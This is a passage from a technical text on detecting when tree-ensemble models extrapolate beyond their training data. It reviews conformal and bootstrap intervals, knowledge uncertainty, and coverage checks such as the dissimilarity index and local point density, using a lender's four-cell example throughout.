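The heating-load data describe simulated buildings with glass areas at a few fixed levels. The models were trained on levels up to 25% and then predicted heating load at 40%, the next level. Averaged over buildings, the quantile forest and the conformalised method predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40%, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Their intervals didn't shift either. An error of 2.6 is modest, but the intervals were too narrow to cover it because the predictions had been so accurate within the training range. In the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with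 speed, all five methods had a coverage of zero.

A poorly scaled interval could still serve as a warning if it were wider where the errors were larger. Lawal and colleagues tested this with the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error, which is 1 if ranking predictions by width gives the same order as ranking them by error. Under the hard shifts, the median correlation across data sets was 0.22 to 0.23 for the two tree-based quantile methods and about zero for split conformal, whose intervals all have the same width. An ensemble of neural networks reached 0.65, although its intervals covered only 60% of the outcomes. A user could in principle raise that coverage by widening the ensemble's intervals by a constant factor, but rescaling a tree model's intervals this way would not make their widths more informative about error.

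The sixth tree-based method did give a warning. It starts from the same LightGBM quantile intervals but uses weighted conformal prediction, which trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. If the new case's own weight is too large relative to the weights of the calibration cases, the interval becomes infinite. This warning comes from comparing inputs, without any contribution from the boosted model. On the five data sets with test cases beyond the training range, the intervals were infinite 98% of the time, including for every building in the heating-load test. The warning was not fully reliable. On the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of the test cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. Under a random split, it also gave infinite intervals for 31% of the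 yacht cases because the calibration set was so small.

Exchangeability can also fail without any change in the inputs. The engine data contain many rows per engine. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on randomly chosen rows instead of whole engines, split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90, because the model's errors were smaller on engines it had been trained on. A lender with several loans per borrower would have the same problem.

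Seven data sets is a small sample, and the five tests beyond the training range each push a single variable past its limit. None of them isolates an unfamiliar combination of values inside the range, like the lender's empty cell. Still, the heating-load result is probably not just bad luck, because a tree model's intervals, like its predictions, stay constant beyond the training range.

### Disagreement among retrained models

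A user can also retrain the model on resampled data (the bootstrap) and see how much the predictions vary. For the lender's empty cell, a standard formula approximates this variation well. The log-odds of a default rate p observed in n cases have a variance of about 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)). This variance is 0.111 for the cell with a 10% default rate and 0.042 for each of the cells with a 60% rate.

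The prediction for the empty cell is the sum of the log-odds of its two neighbours minus the log-odds of the cell with both features low. The three samples are independent, so their variances add up:

0.042 + 0.042 + 0.111 = 0.194

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.44. About 95% of the retrained models therefore have log-odds within 0.86 (1.96 × 0.44) of 3.01, or probabilities between 90% and 98%.

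This range reflects only how precisely the data determine the three filled cells, but a reader would conclude from it that the data determine the default rate quite well. The retrained models agree because they share the same additive form, and no resample can contain a borrower whose outcome would contradict that form.

The retrained models' predicted probabilities vary less in the empty cell than in neighbouring cells. Their standard deviation is about two percentage points in the empty cell, compared with five for borrowers with one high feature. The predictions in the empty cell look stable partly because probabilities near 100% have little room to vary.

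Retraining with a different tree depth is more informative than resampling. Boosted trees with two splits on a path predict about 60% for the empty cell, and they still predict about 60% when resampled. Predictions vary little within each depth but differ by 35 points between the two depths. A large difference between depths shows that the prediction depends on the form of the model. A small difference is weaker evidence that it does not, because models of both depths may fill a gap in the same way.

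### Knowledge uncertainty

Disagreement is also the basis of the standard measure of knowledge uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, applied this measure to ensembles whose members are complete boosted models. It starts from the entropy of a prediction,

H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

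which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.693 at 50%. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M,

knowledge uncertainty = H(mean of the pₘ) − mean of the H(pₘ)

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the noise in the outcome as the individual models estimate it. The difference is the knowledge uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the models. If two models both predict 50%, each term is 0.693 and the knowledge uncertainty is zero. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, the mean is still 50%, but each model has an entropy of only 0.199, so the knowledge uncertainty is 0.495. For numerical outcomes, knowledge uncertainty is measured as the variance of the models' mean predictions.

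The measure fails for the lender's table when the bootstrap models use one split per tree. In a filled cell with n cases, it is about 1 / (2n), or 0.005 when n is 100.

| Debt | Rent | Mean prediction | Total uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 10% | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| high | low | 60% | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| low | high | 60% | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| high | high (empty) | 95% | 0.20 | just under 0.005 |

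The empty cell has the lowest total uncertainty, and its knowledge uncertainty is no higher than that of cells with 100 borrowers each.

Malinin and colleagues got a much better result on a grid they made themselves, where knowledge uncertainty perfectly separated the empty cells from the filled ones. The grid had two features with nine categories each. They left a heart-shaped group of its 81 cells empty and placed 1,000 cases in each of the others. They then trained ten boosted models of 1,000 trees each, adding random noise at each step so that the models would differ.

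The outcomes probably explain the difference from the lender's table. Malinin and colleagues drew the average outcome of each cell at random, so no additive pattern could fit the data, and the trees had to combine both features. Such a model's prediction in an empty cell depends on its splits, which vary from model to model. In the lender's table, an additive model fits the filled cells exactly, so nothing in the data causes the models to differ. Disagreement therefore shows that the training procedure does not determine the prediction, but agreement may mean either that the data determine it or only that the models share an assumption.

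Malinin and colleagues also tested eight real classification data sets and ten real regression data sets. They took rows from an unrelated data set as unfamiliar inputs and rescaled them to match the averages and spreads of the original features. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that an unfamiliar row gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. Knowledge uncertainty from ten independent models, with each tree trained on a random half of the data, scored 0.87 to 0.99 on the classification tasks, while total uncertainty from the same models scored 0.47 to 0.86. On the regression tasks, knowledge uncertainty scored from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 1.00.

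These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Data from songs or medical scans, entered as loan applications, are likely to be unusual in many features at once, whereas an applicant from an empty cell has only familiar values. The measure was also worse than total uncertainty at finding the model's errors on ordinary test cases, probably because most of those errors came from noise. In the synthetic data, the measure was much smaller than the estimated noise and hardly changed the total, so a user who monitors only total uncertainty could miss the signal.

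Ten boosted models take ten times as much computation as one, so Malinin and colleagues proposed a "virtual" ensemble that needs only one. Its members are shortened versions of a single 1,000-tree model, cut off after every 50th tree in the second half. This still worked on the grid with the empty heart, but on a spiral of three classes with continuous features it was poor at distinguishing unfamiliar regions from class boundaries. On real data it scored 0.67 to 0.93 for classification and was worse than guessing on five of the ten regression tasks. On the heating-load data, the independent models scored 1.00 and the virtual ensemble 0.32.

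The members of a virtual ensemble share at least their first 500 trees and differ only in later corrections, which are usually small. In an empty cell, these corrections may be close to zero. In the numerical version of the lender's table, for example, the boosted prediction for the empty cell approaches 20 after a handful of trees. From then on, all the shortened models predict about that value, which no training case reached.

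Random forests do not have this drawback, because their trees grow independently. Malinin and colleagues divided a forest of 1,000 trees into ten groups of 100 and compared the groups' predictions. This comparison detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as ten separate forests did, with no extra training. Boosted ensembles usually detected them better than either method.

Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, note that virtual ensembles have no formal guarantees. They change the boosting procedure to average trees across rounds, and prove that its predictions then follow a normal distribution as the data grow. From this they derive a "reproduction interval", a range for the prediction of a second model trained on a fresh data set of the same kind. Because both data sets vary, this range is about 1.4 times as wide as a confidence interval.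 For the lender's empty cell, it would run from about 86% to 99%. This would show how much a retrained model's prediction might differ, but a fresh data set from the same lender would have the same empty cell.

### Conformal intervals calibrated by region

If a conformal guarantee holds only on average, the user can make it more local by dividing the input space into regions in advance and computing a separate cutoff from the calibration cases in each. The guarantee then holds within every region. For 95% intervals, the cutoff becomes infinite in a region with fewer than 19 calibration cases, because the required rank exceeds the number of cases. This warns the user that the region has too few calibration cases for a finite interval. With the lender's four cells as regions, an applicant with high debt and high rent would appropriately get an infinite interval.

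Useful regions are small, and small regions often have too few cases. *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) forms regions from the leaves of the boosted model. Two cases belong to the same region if they reach the same leaves in the first few trees, and the method keeps dividing a region, tree by tree, while it has enough calibration cases. In the main experiments, the minimum was 50 cases or 0.5% of the calibration set, whichever was larger. The method merges any region that ends up below the minimum with the most similar region.

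Merging makes the cutoffs more stable but removes the warning. A new case whose path of leaves leads to none of the groups gets the cutoff for the whole calibration set. An applicant from the lender's empty cell, with high debt and high rent, might not even get that cutoff. Suppose the outcome is the amount lost and the first tree splits on debt. The calibration borrowers with high debt all have low rent, so the method never divides them by rent, and the applicant gets the cutoff for high-debt borrowers. If that cutoff is 1 and the model predicts a loss of 20, the interval runs from 19 to 21.

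Santos and colleagues tested the method on 11 data sets with random splits and a target of 90%. They scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for misses. The confidence intervals in their table show a statistically clear improvement over a single global cutoff on seven data sets, although they report eight in the text. Other adaptive methods did better on several data sets. No more than 1.06% of cases needed the global fallback.

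Neither random splits nor a simulation with a deliberate gap can show what happens in empty regions. Santos and colleagues describe the simulation as a test of extrapolation across unsupported intervals, but it generates no outcomes inside the gap, so the coverage of the prediction intervals can't be measured there. The method addresses noise that differs between populated regions. For an empty region, the absence of matching calibration cases would be a better warning than the interval the method gives instead.

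### Intervals based on an assumption about slopes

Any conclusion about outcomes in a region without data requires an assumption that connects the region to the data. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) makes this assumption explicit. In its simplest form, it states that the true function's slope in any given direction stays within the range of slopes the function has in that direction within the observed data. A more general version applies the same condition to higher derivatives.

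Suppose the data cover values of x from 0 to 10, the function's slope there varies between 0 and 2, and its value at 10 is 15. At x = 14, the function must then lie between 15 and 15 + 4 × 2 = 23. With several features, every observed point gives such a range for the new input, and the method keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Within the data the two bounds meet, so the method changes nothing there.

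For a 95% prediction interval, Pfister and Bühlmann apply the lower bound to the 2.5% quantile and the upper bound to the 97.5% quantile. If both quantiles satisfy the assumption, the exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every input, including those far from the data. This is stronger than a conformal guarantee, which holds only on average. With bounds estimated from data, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

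They also divide the gap between the bounds by the standard deviation of the noise to get a score for extrapolation. A score of 1 means that the uncertainty from missing data is as large as the noise. Unlike a plain distance to the nearest training case, the score stays at zero if an input is unusual only in a feature that does not affect the outcome.

Tree models need extra work because their predictions form a step function, whose slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Pfister and Bühlmann fit smooth local curves to the model's predictions at the training points, using a random forest to decide which points count as neighbours. The quality of the bounds depends on the slopes estimated from these curves, and slopes are hard to estimate when there are many features.

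The method does not apply to the lender's table as it stands, because it allows categorical features only if no extrapolation occurs in them. It does apply if debt and rent are recorded as continuous amounts, but it may still give no warning. Suppose the expected loss rises by 1 for each extra 1,000 of debt and by 2 for each extra 1,000 of monthly rent, and that these slopes are constant over all observed borrowers. The assumption then requires the same slopes in the empty corner, so the upper and lower bounds both equal the additive prediction and the extrapolation score is zero. If debt and rent interact only when both are high, the assumption is false in exactly the region where the lender has no data to test it.

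## Checking data coverage without the model

In Lawal and colleagues' tests, only one tree-based method gave a useful warning beyond the training range, and it relied on a classifier that compared new inputs with old ones. A user can make the same kind of comparison directly, using only the training features and the new input. This check does not require outcomes, so a lender can run it before training a model, or on applicants who have not yet had time to repay or default.

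The check that needs the least computation stores two numbers per feature, and the one that needs the most trains a second model. It makes sense to run the less demanding checks first, because one of them is enough to reject many bad inputs.

### The range of each feature

The user records the smallest and largest training value of every feature and flags an input unless

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every feature j

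For a categorical feature, the equivalent of a range check is to compare each value with a list of the categories in the training data. These checks take almost no time and find gross errors, such as an age of 950. *Diagnosing extrapolation* (Hooker, 2004) lists mistyped values and slow drift in the inputs among the situations where extrapolation causes trouble.

It does not detect the lender's empty cell, because high debt and high rent each occur in the training data.

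A single extreme case can also make the check nearly useless for a feature. If one borrower in the table earns 5 million, every income up to 5 million passes. Trimming the tails avoids this, but each additional feature trimmed can exclude more cases. *J-PLUS* (2021), a study that sorted objects from a sky survey into stars, galaxies and quasars, cut 2.5% from each end of the distribution of each of 12 brightness measurements. 66% of the catalogue fell inside all 12 intervals, and accuracy on a blind test was 95.5%. With rough density contours instead, the study kept about 89%, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 96.1%.

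Ecologists who map where a species could live use a graded version of the range check called the multivariate environmental similarity surface, which Elith, Kearney and Phillips introduced in 2010. It scores each climate variable at a location by where its value falls among the reference values, with a negative score if the value is outside their range. The location's overall score is the lowest of these. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) object that methods based on minima and maxima miss gaps inside the range and unobserved combinations of values.

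A stricter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all training cases. An input lies inside it if some weighted average of training cases, with no negative weights, equals the input. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) cites King and Zeng's result that linear programming can check this efficiently. The lender's three filled cells form a triangle, and the fourth corner lies outside it, so the hull check flags an applicant with high debt and high rent. But the check can miss large empty areas inside the hull, especially when features are correlated. With yes-or-no features, it can be too strict, because every combination absent from the training data lies outside the hull, even if the difference is harmless.

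### Counts for pairs and triples of features

To find unfamiliar combinations, the user can divide each numerical feature into bins and count the training cases in every cell formed by two features:

n(j, a; k, b) = number of training cases with feature j in bin a and feature k in bin b

A new input belongs to one cell for each pair of features, and the user flags the input if any of those cells holds fewer cases than a chosen minimum. The lender's data has no cases with both high debt and high rent, so this check flags any applicant with both. It also shows which two features are responsible, which a loan officer can understand without any statistics.

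Software testers use the same counts to measure combinatorial coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of t values that appear in a data set. The lender's table contains all four single values (100% coverage) and three of the four pairs (75%). A related measure is the share of value pairs in a new data set that are missing from the old one. A lender could compute it for applications from a new district before using the model there.

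With 20 features there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. At ten bins per feature, the pairs have 19,000 cells in total, which a computer can fill in one pass through the table. The 1,140 triples have 1.14 million cells, which still take little computation to fill. But a training set of 5,000 cases puts an average of 50 cases in each pair cell and only five in each triple cell, so many triple cells will be empty by chance.

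Pair counts alone would miss the gap in the earlier example with three yes-or-no features, in which no case had all three high. Every pair of high values occurs in the cases with two high features, so an applicant with all three high passes the pair check. Counting triples reveals the gap because the count for all three high is zero. In general, counting combinations of t features can't reveal a gap that appears only when t + 1 features are considered together.

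Wide bins can also hide gaps in the data. If incomes of 20,000 and 80,000 share a bin, the counts don't show a gap between them. Narrower bins reveal it but leave fewer cases in each cell. *Sparse Density Trees and Lists*, which estimates densities for yes-or-no and categorical data, notes that histograms in general lose accuracy as the number of dimensions grows. It instead uses a tree whose leaves each have a constant density, so the cells can vary in size.

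False alarms also add up as more pairs of features are checked. Suppose an ordinary applicant has a 0.1% chance of landing in an empty cell for any one pair. Over 190 pairs, if the chances are roughly independent, about 17% of ordinary applicants will land in at least one empty cell. A user can check only the pairs that experts consider important, but this may leave out a pair that matters.

A plot may be enough to check a single pair of features. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* draws one curve per training case, showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, and puts a dot at the case's actual value. Colouring the curves by a second feature shows which combinations of the two have no dots. The dots come from the data alone and show where the gaps are, while the curves show what the model predicts across them.

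### Distance to the training data

Distances avoid bins altogether. The simplest version measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, taking spread and correlation into account:

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the vector of feature means and S is the features' covariance matrix. Mesgaran and colleagues used this distance to compare climates. For the lender's table, with low coded as 0 and high as 1, D² is 2 in every filled cell and 8 in the empty one. The distance is larger there because debt and rent are negatively correlated in the training data, and an applicant with both high goes against that pattern.

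Distance from the centre of the training data does not reveal a gap in the middle. If all borrowers are either young with low incomes or old with high incomes, the centre lies between the two groups, where there are no borrowers. The distance to the nearest training case is large in any wide gap, so it avoids this problem.

Chemists have long used such distances. They call the set of molecules for which a model is reliable its applicability domain. In 2004, Sheridan and colleagues reported that a molecule's similarity to those in the training set was a good guide to the accuracy of its prediction. A 2005 workshop report by Netzeva and colleagues reviewed ways to define the applicability domain. Meyer and Pebesma applied the idea to environmental maps, where a model trained on data from a few field sites has to predict for a whole continent.

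Their measure, the dissimilarity index, takes four steps:

1. Scale each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that units do not matter.
2. Multiply each scaled feature by its importance in the model, so that differences in influential features count for more.
3. Find the straight-line distance d(x) from the input to the nearest training case.
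4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training cases:

DI(x) = d(x) / d̄

An index of 0 means the input matches a training case, and an index above 1 means it is further from its nearest training case than training cases are from each other on average.

In the lender's table, both features have a standard deviation of 0.471, so the step from low to high has a scaled length of 1 / 0.471 = 2.12. With both feature importances set to 1, the average distance between two training borrowers is 1.61. An applicant with high debt and high rent is one step from the nearest borrowers, which gives an index of 2.12 / 1.61 = 1.31. Applicants in the filled cells have an index of 0.

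Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off using cross-validation, in which the user splits the training data into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. They compute the index of every training case from its nearest neighbour in a different fold. The cut-off is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.10 and 0.30, for example, the cut-off can be at most 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60.

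The inputs up to the cut-off form the model's "area of applicability". Cross-validation measures errors at certain distances from the training data, so its error estimate should hold for new inputs at similar distances but may not hold further out. In the lender's table, every borrower has identical neighbours in the other folds, so the cut-off is 0 and the empty cell is clearly outside the area.

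### How well the area of applicability works

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated tasks, in which a random forest learned to predict an artificial outcome across Europe from samples at 25 to 100 locations. Because the outcome was artificial, they knew its true value at every point on the map. The forest's error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability and was considerably larger outside it.

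One task, with 50 locations and outcomes between 0 and 1, shows the difference. The errors below are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Part of the map | Error |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation estimate | 0.08 |
| Inside the area of applicability | 0.07 |
| Whole map | 0.10 |
| Outside the area of applicability | 0.44 |

The index was much less informative about differences in error within the area. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to predict the size of the error at each point there, it explained only 21% of the variation, averaged over the simulations. The simulated outcomes were clear functions of the climate variables, so most errors came from missing coverage. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between the index and the error for outcomes that the features predict poorly, as is often the case with loan defaults.

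The area also depends on how the user forms the folds. In a second example, 500 training points lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every point had a neighbour from its own cluster in another fold, so the cut-off was small. The cross-validation error was 0.019, and most of Europe was outside the area. When whole clusters formed the folds, the cut-off was larger, the estimated error rose to 0.036 and the area covered much more of the map. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, roughly consistent with the estimates, so a larger area of applicability does not in itself indicate a better model. A lender with several loans per borrower should likewise keep each borrower's loans in one fold.

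Distances depend on a feature's scale, whereas a tree's splits depend mainly on the order of its values. Replacing income with its logarithm keeps the borrowers in the same order, so a forest can make the same splits and its predictions hardly change. But the distances do change. The step from 20,000 to 40,000 is half as long as the step from 40,000 to 80,000 on the original scale, and equally long on the logarithmic scale. The same applicant may therefore be inside the area on one scale and outside it on the other, and the model's predictions are no basis for choosing between the scales.

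### Local density

The dissimilarity index depends only on the nearest training case. Suppose a clerk once mistakenly approved a borrower with high debt and high rent. Every later applicant in that cell has an identical neighbour, so the index falls from 1.31 to 0. The cut-off stays at 0 because the stray borrower's own index is an outlier. The whole cell is now inside the area of applicability because of one borrower, whose outcome may have been a matter of luck.

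Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, a paper in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development*, propose to count neighbours instead. Their local point density is the number of training cases close enough to the input to pass the earlier cut-off:

LPD(x) = number of training cases i with d(x, i) / d̄ ≤ cut-off

Here d(x, i) is the weighted distance from the input to training case i. The count is 0 outside the area of applicability and at least 1 inside it. For the lender, it is 100 in each filled cell and 1 in the cell with the stray borrower. In similar work in chemistry, Sahigara and colleagues used distances to several neighbours in 2013, and Aniceto and colleagues added local density in 2016.

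Schumacher and colleagues give a classification example in which the training case nearest to a new input belongs to one class but stands alone, while a group of cases slightly further away belongs to another. Most classifiers would predict the lone case's class, and the short distance to that case would make the prediction look better supported than it is.

They then tested the count on an artificial outcome across Europe, much like Meyer and Pebesma's. They trained one forest on 100 random locations and another on ten clusters of ten. For each forest, they fitted two curves to the cross-validation errors, one estimating the error from the dissimilarity index and the other from the count. The last two rows show how much of the variation in the true error each curve explained inside the area of applicability.

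| | Random locations | Clustered locations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation error | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True error, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True error inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| Variation explained by the index | 57% | 40% |
| Variation explained by the count | 74% | 71% |

The count predicted error better in both cases, and the difference was larger for the clustered data. Places inside the area with few similar training cases had errors above the cross-validation estimate, and places with many had errors well below it. The index was also less accurate where the count was low, as one would expect if isolated neighbours distorted it. But for the clustered data, error estimates based on the count were much too high in some regions.

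These percentages describe errors averaged over small groups of points with similar values, so they do not measure how well the count predicts the error for a single input. The evidence also comes from one artificial outcome and one sample of each kind. Schumacher and colleagues call for tests on less regular outcomes.

Counts from different data sets are not comparable. The average point on the map had 31 similar training cases in the clustered scenario and 18 in the random one, although the clustered sample represented the map less well. Neighbours in other folds were further away in the clustered data, which raised the distance cut-off, so more cases fell within it. A lender who changes the folds will therefore get different counts from the same table.

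Schumacher and colleagues also applied the count to a map of plant species richness in South America, made with a random forest trained on 703 field sites. In the western Amazon, the dissimilarity index was low, which suggested good coverage, but the count showed that only a few training sites were similar. True richness isn't known across the whole continent, so the map can't be used to check whether predictions in the western Amazon are actually worse. Ecologists can still use the count to decide where to sample next.

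The calculation is slow for large tables because it compares every new input with every training case. The South American map has 226,962 points, so even with only 703 training sites it requires about 160 million distances. Schumacher and colleagues suggest saving time by using a random subset of the training data or stopping the count at a maximum. The calculation takes little time for a lender who scores one application at a time against 100,000 past loans.

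### A classifier that separates real cases from scattered ones

Hooker's 2004 paper replaces distances with a trained classifier. The user labels the training cases "real", scatters the same number of artificial points evenly over the input space, usually the box formed by the observed ranges, and trains the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The extrapolation risk R(x), which Munson and Kegelmeyer adopted from Hooker, is the share of scattered points among all points near an input x. The classifier's predicted probability of "scattered" is an estimate of R(x). A risk above 0.5 means that real cases are sparser at x than they would be if they were spread evenly, and Hooker's test classifies such a point as extrapolation. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* suggests setting the risk to 1 outside the observed ranges.

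With the lender's 300 borrowers, 75 of the 300 scattered points fall in each cell. The risk is 75 / (75 + 100) = 0.43 in the filled cells and 75 / 75 = 1 in the empty one. Adding the stray borrower to the empty cell lowers its risk only to 0.99. The next table compares the checks on the same cells.

| Check | Filled cells | Empty cell | Same cell with one stray borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each feature | within range | within range | within range |
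| Pair count | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Dissimilarity index (cut-off 0) | 0 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Local point density | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Extrapolation risk (cut-off 0.5) | 0.43 | 1 | 0.99 |

The classifier has to be flexible enough to isolate the gap. A tree with a single split on debt has 100 real borrowers and 150 scattered points in its high-debt leaf. The risk is then 0.6 for everyone with high debt, including the 100 borrowers whose cell is well filled. A second split, on rent, separates the two cells.

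A tree may also stop too early. Suppose 150 borrowers have both features low, 150 have both high, and the other two cells are empty. Splitting on debt puts 150 real and 150 scattered points on each side. This first split brings no improvement, so a tree that requires improvement from every split will not make it. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019), a paper on machine learning in physical systems such as robots, avoids this by letting the tree make several useless splits in a row before it stops.

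Scattering enough points becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose the real cases occupy the middle half of each feature's range. With two features, this region is a quarter of the full space, but with 20 features it is about one millionth, and 10,000 scattered points will probably all miss it. If no scattered points fall near the data, the classifier's boundary can lie almost anywhere between the two groups, and inputs well outside the data may be classified as real.

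Hooker's solution for trees is to calculate how many evenly spread points each box should contain, without scattering any. The expected number is proportional to the box's size, so a box that spans half the range of debt and a third of the range of rent should contain one sixth of the points. The tree can use these expected numbers in place of counts when it chooses its splits. Munson and Kegelmeyer trained 100 such trees on resamples of the real data and averaged their risks. They found that the average was more accurate than a single tree on artificial data with a known risk.

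Using exact numbers removes the sampling error, but the definition of risk still has a problem. With 10,000 scattered points, the expected number in a box that spans half the range of each of 20 features is about 0.01. If the box contains one real case, its risk is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%, even though one case is little evidence for so large a region. The risk is low because evenly spread data would be so sparse in 20 dimensions that almost any box containing a real case looks dense by comparison.

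Gu and Easwaran get around this by resetting the number of scattered points in a box to the number of real cases before each split. They score the finished boxes one feature at a time instead of by volume:

S = sum over features j of wⱼ × n / (n + sⱼ × E)

Here n is the number of training cases in the box, sⱼ is the share of feature j's range that the box spans, and wⱼ is the feature's importance. E is the size of the training set divided by the number of features. With 1,000 cases and ten features, E is 100. A box with 20 cases that spans half of a feature's range gets 20 / (20 + 100 × 0.5) = 29% of the credit for that feature, and one that spans 5% of the range gets 20 / (20 + 100 × 0.05) = 80%. The score adds the credit for each feature instead of multiplying the widths, so it does not shrink toward zero when there are many features.

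One rule accepts a classifier's prediction only if both its confidence and the coverage score are high enough. A test of this rule compared the classifier's accuracy above and below a cut-off on the coverage score, using only cases for which the classifier was confident.

| Task and classifier | Required confidence | Coverage cut-off | Accuracy above | Accuracy below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot steering, neural network | 0.9 | 0.6 | 93.0% | 91.8% |
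| Robot steering, support vector machine | 0.9 | 0.6 | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| Robot steering, support vector machine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.8 | 0.2 | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.8 | 0.4 | 90.7% | 87.9% |

The average confidence above and below the cut-off was nearly the same in each row, so the coverage score added information beyond the model's confidence. The gain was small on the robot task and disappeared at the highest cut-off. It was larger for breast cancer but varied with the cut-off. Gu and Easwaran drew their test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, so the low-scoring cases came from sparse regions rather than empty ones. None of the models was a tree ensemble.

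### Many features and irrelevant ones

As the number of features grows, it becomes harder to distinguish near cases from far ones. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, each with the same spread. The table shows how much the distances between random pairs of cases vary, as a percentage of the average distance.

| Number of features | Standard deviation of the distance |
|---|---|
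| 2 | 52% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 7% |

With 100 features, almost all cases are about equally far apart, and a case's nearest neighbor is not much closer than the others. Correlated features behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so distances in real tables usually vary more than this.

Irrelevant features make the problem worse because they add to every distance without affecting the outcome. Suppose the lender's table gains 20 random columns unrelated to default. Without these columns, an applicant with high debt and low rent is at distance 0 from 100 borrowers, and an applicant from the empty cell is at distance 2.12 from the nearest borrower. With them, the typical distances to the nearest borrower are roughly 4.4 and 4.7. This distance varies by more than that gap among applicants within one cell, so no cut-off would separate the empty cell from the filled ones.

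Irrelevant features can distort volumes, just as they distort distances. A box that is very narrow along one irrelevant feature has a tiny volume, so the few cases in it look dense. Gu and Easwaran therefore include feature importances in their score and in the choice of splits.

Meyer and Pebesma's weights have the same purpose. In their example with 50 locations, only six of the 19 climate variables were used to generate the outcome. The correlation between the dissimilarity index and the size of the true error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without them. The gain is moderate, and it comes from a simulation in which the forest had learned the outcome well.

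Weights taken from the model also bring its mistakes into the check. Suppose the default rate in the lender's table is 10% for borrowers with low debt, whatever their rent, and 60% for those with high debt and low rent. Rent then makes no difference in the training data, and a model will give it an importance of zero. With that weight, an applicant with high debt and high rent is at distance 0 from the borrowers with high debt and low rent. The dissimilarity index is 0, the local point density is 100, and the cell looks fully covered. But a weight of zero is right only if rent also makes no difference for people with high debt, and the table contains no evidence of that.

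Munson and Kegelmeyer's news experiment is a real example of the same danger. Their classifier did not use the feature that distinguished the unseen real-estate articles, so a distance weighted by the classifier's feature importances would have given that feature almost no weight.

Meyer and Pebesma measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the cases and recording how much the forest's error grows. Hooker and Mentch object to this practice because shuffling creates combinations of values that the training data never contained. The weights in the check for extrapolation come from these importance scores, so they depend partly on how the model extrapolates.

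Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that their count depends on any feature the model relies on by accident, such as one that reflects how the data were collected. They argue that the count is especially valuable then, because a high density of training cases lowers the risk of poor extrapolation. This argument is unconvincing if the feature itself is the problem. If a lender's model relies on which version of the application form a borrower filled in, borrowers will count as similar because they used the same form, and a high count will be weak evidence about their risk of default.

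Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set the weights before modelling begins. A credit analyst would probably give rent some weight even if it made no difference in past data, which would keep the empty cell distant from its neighbours. Experts can get the weights wrong too, but not because of the same gap in the data. One can also compute the index twice, once with the model's weights and once with equal weights. An applicant who is close by the first measure and far by the second differs from past borrowers mainly in features with little weight in the model, and someone who knows the business can judge whether those low weights are plausible.

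## Checking support through the leaves a case reaches

To check whether the training data support a prediction for a new case, the user can record the leaf it reaches in each tree of the fitted ensemble and look for training cases that reach nearly all the same leaves. The model treats two cases alike to the extent that they share leaves. Unlike a distance check, this comparison doesn't require a scale and a weight for every feature.

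### Why leaf counts mislead

A simpler check, which flags a new case if any leaf it reaches holds few training cases, fails in the lender's four-cell example. With one-split trees, an applicant with high debt and high rent reaches the high-debt leaf in some trees and the high-rent leaf in the others. Each of these leaves holds 100 borrowers, so the check does not flag the applicant.

The number of training cases in a leaf generally can't show that a region is empty, because every leaf contains some. A minimum leaf size raises the smallest possible count everywhere, including in regions without data. In the lender's table, the important fact is that the two groups of 100 have no one in common, since everyone in the high-debt leaf has low rent and everyone in the high-rent leaf has low debt.

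Suppose the boosted model has 100 one-split trees, half splitting on debt and half on rent. The last column compares the leaves each applicant reaches with those the most similar borrower reaches.

| Debt | Rent | Smallest leaf count | Trees in which the leaves differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 200 | 0 |
| high | low | 100 | 0 |
| low | high | 100 | 0 |
| high | high (empty) | 100 | 50 |

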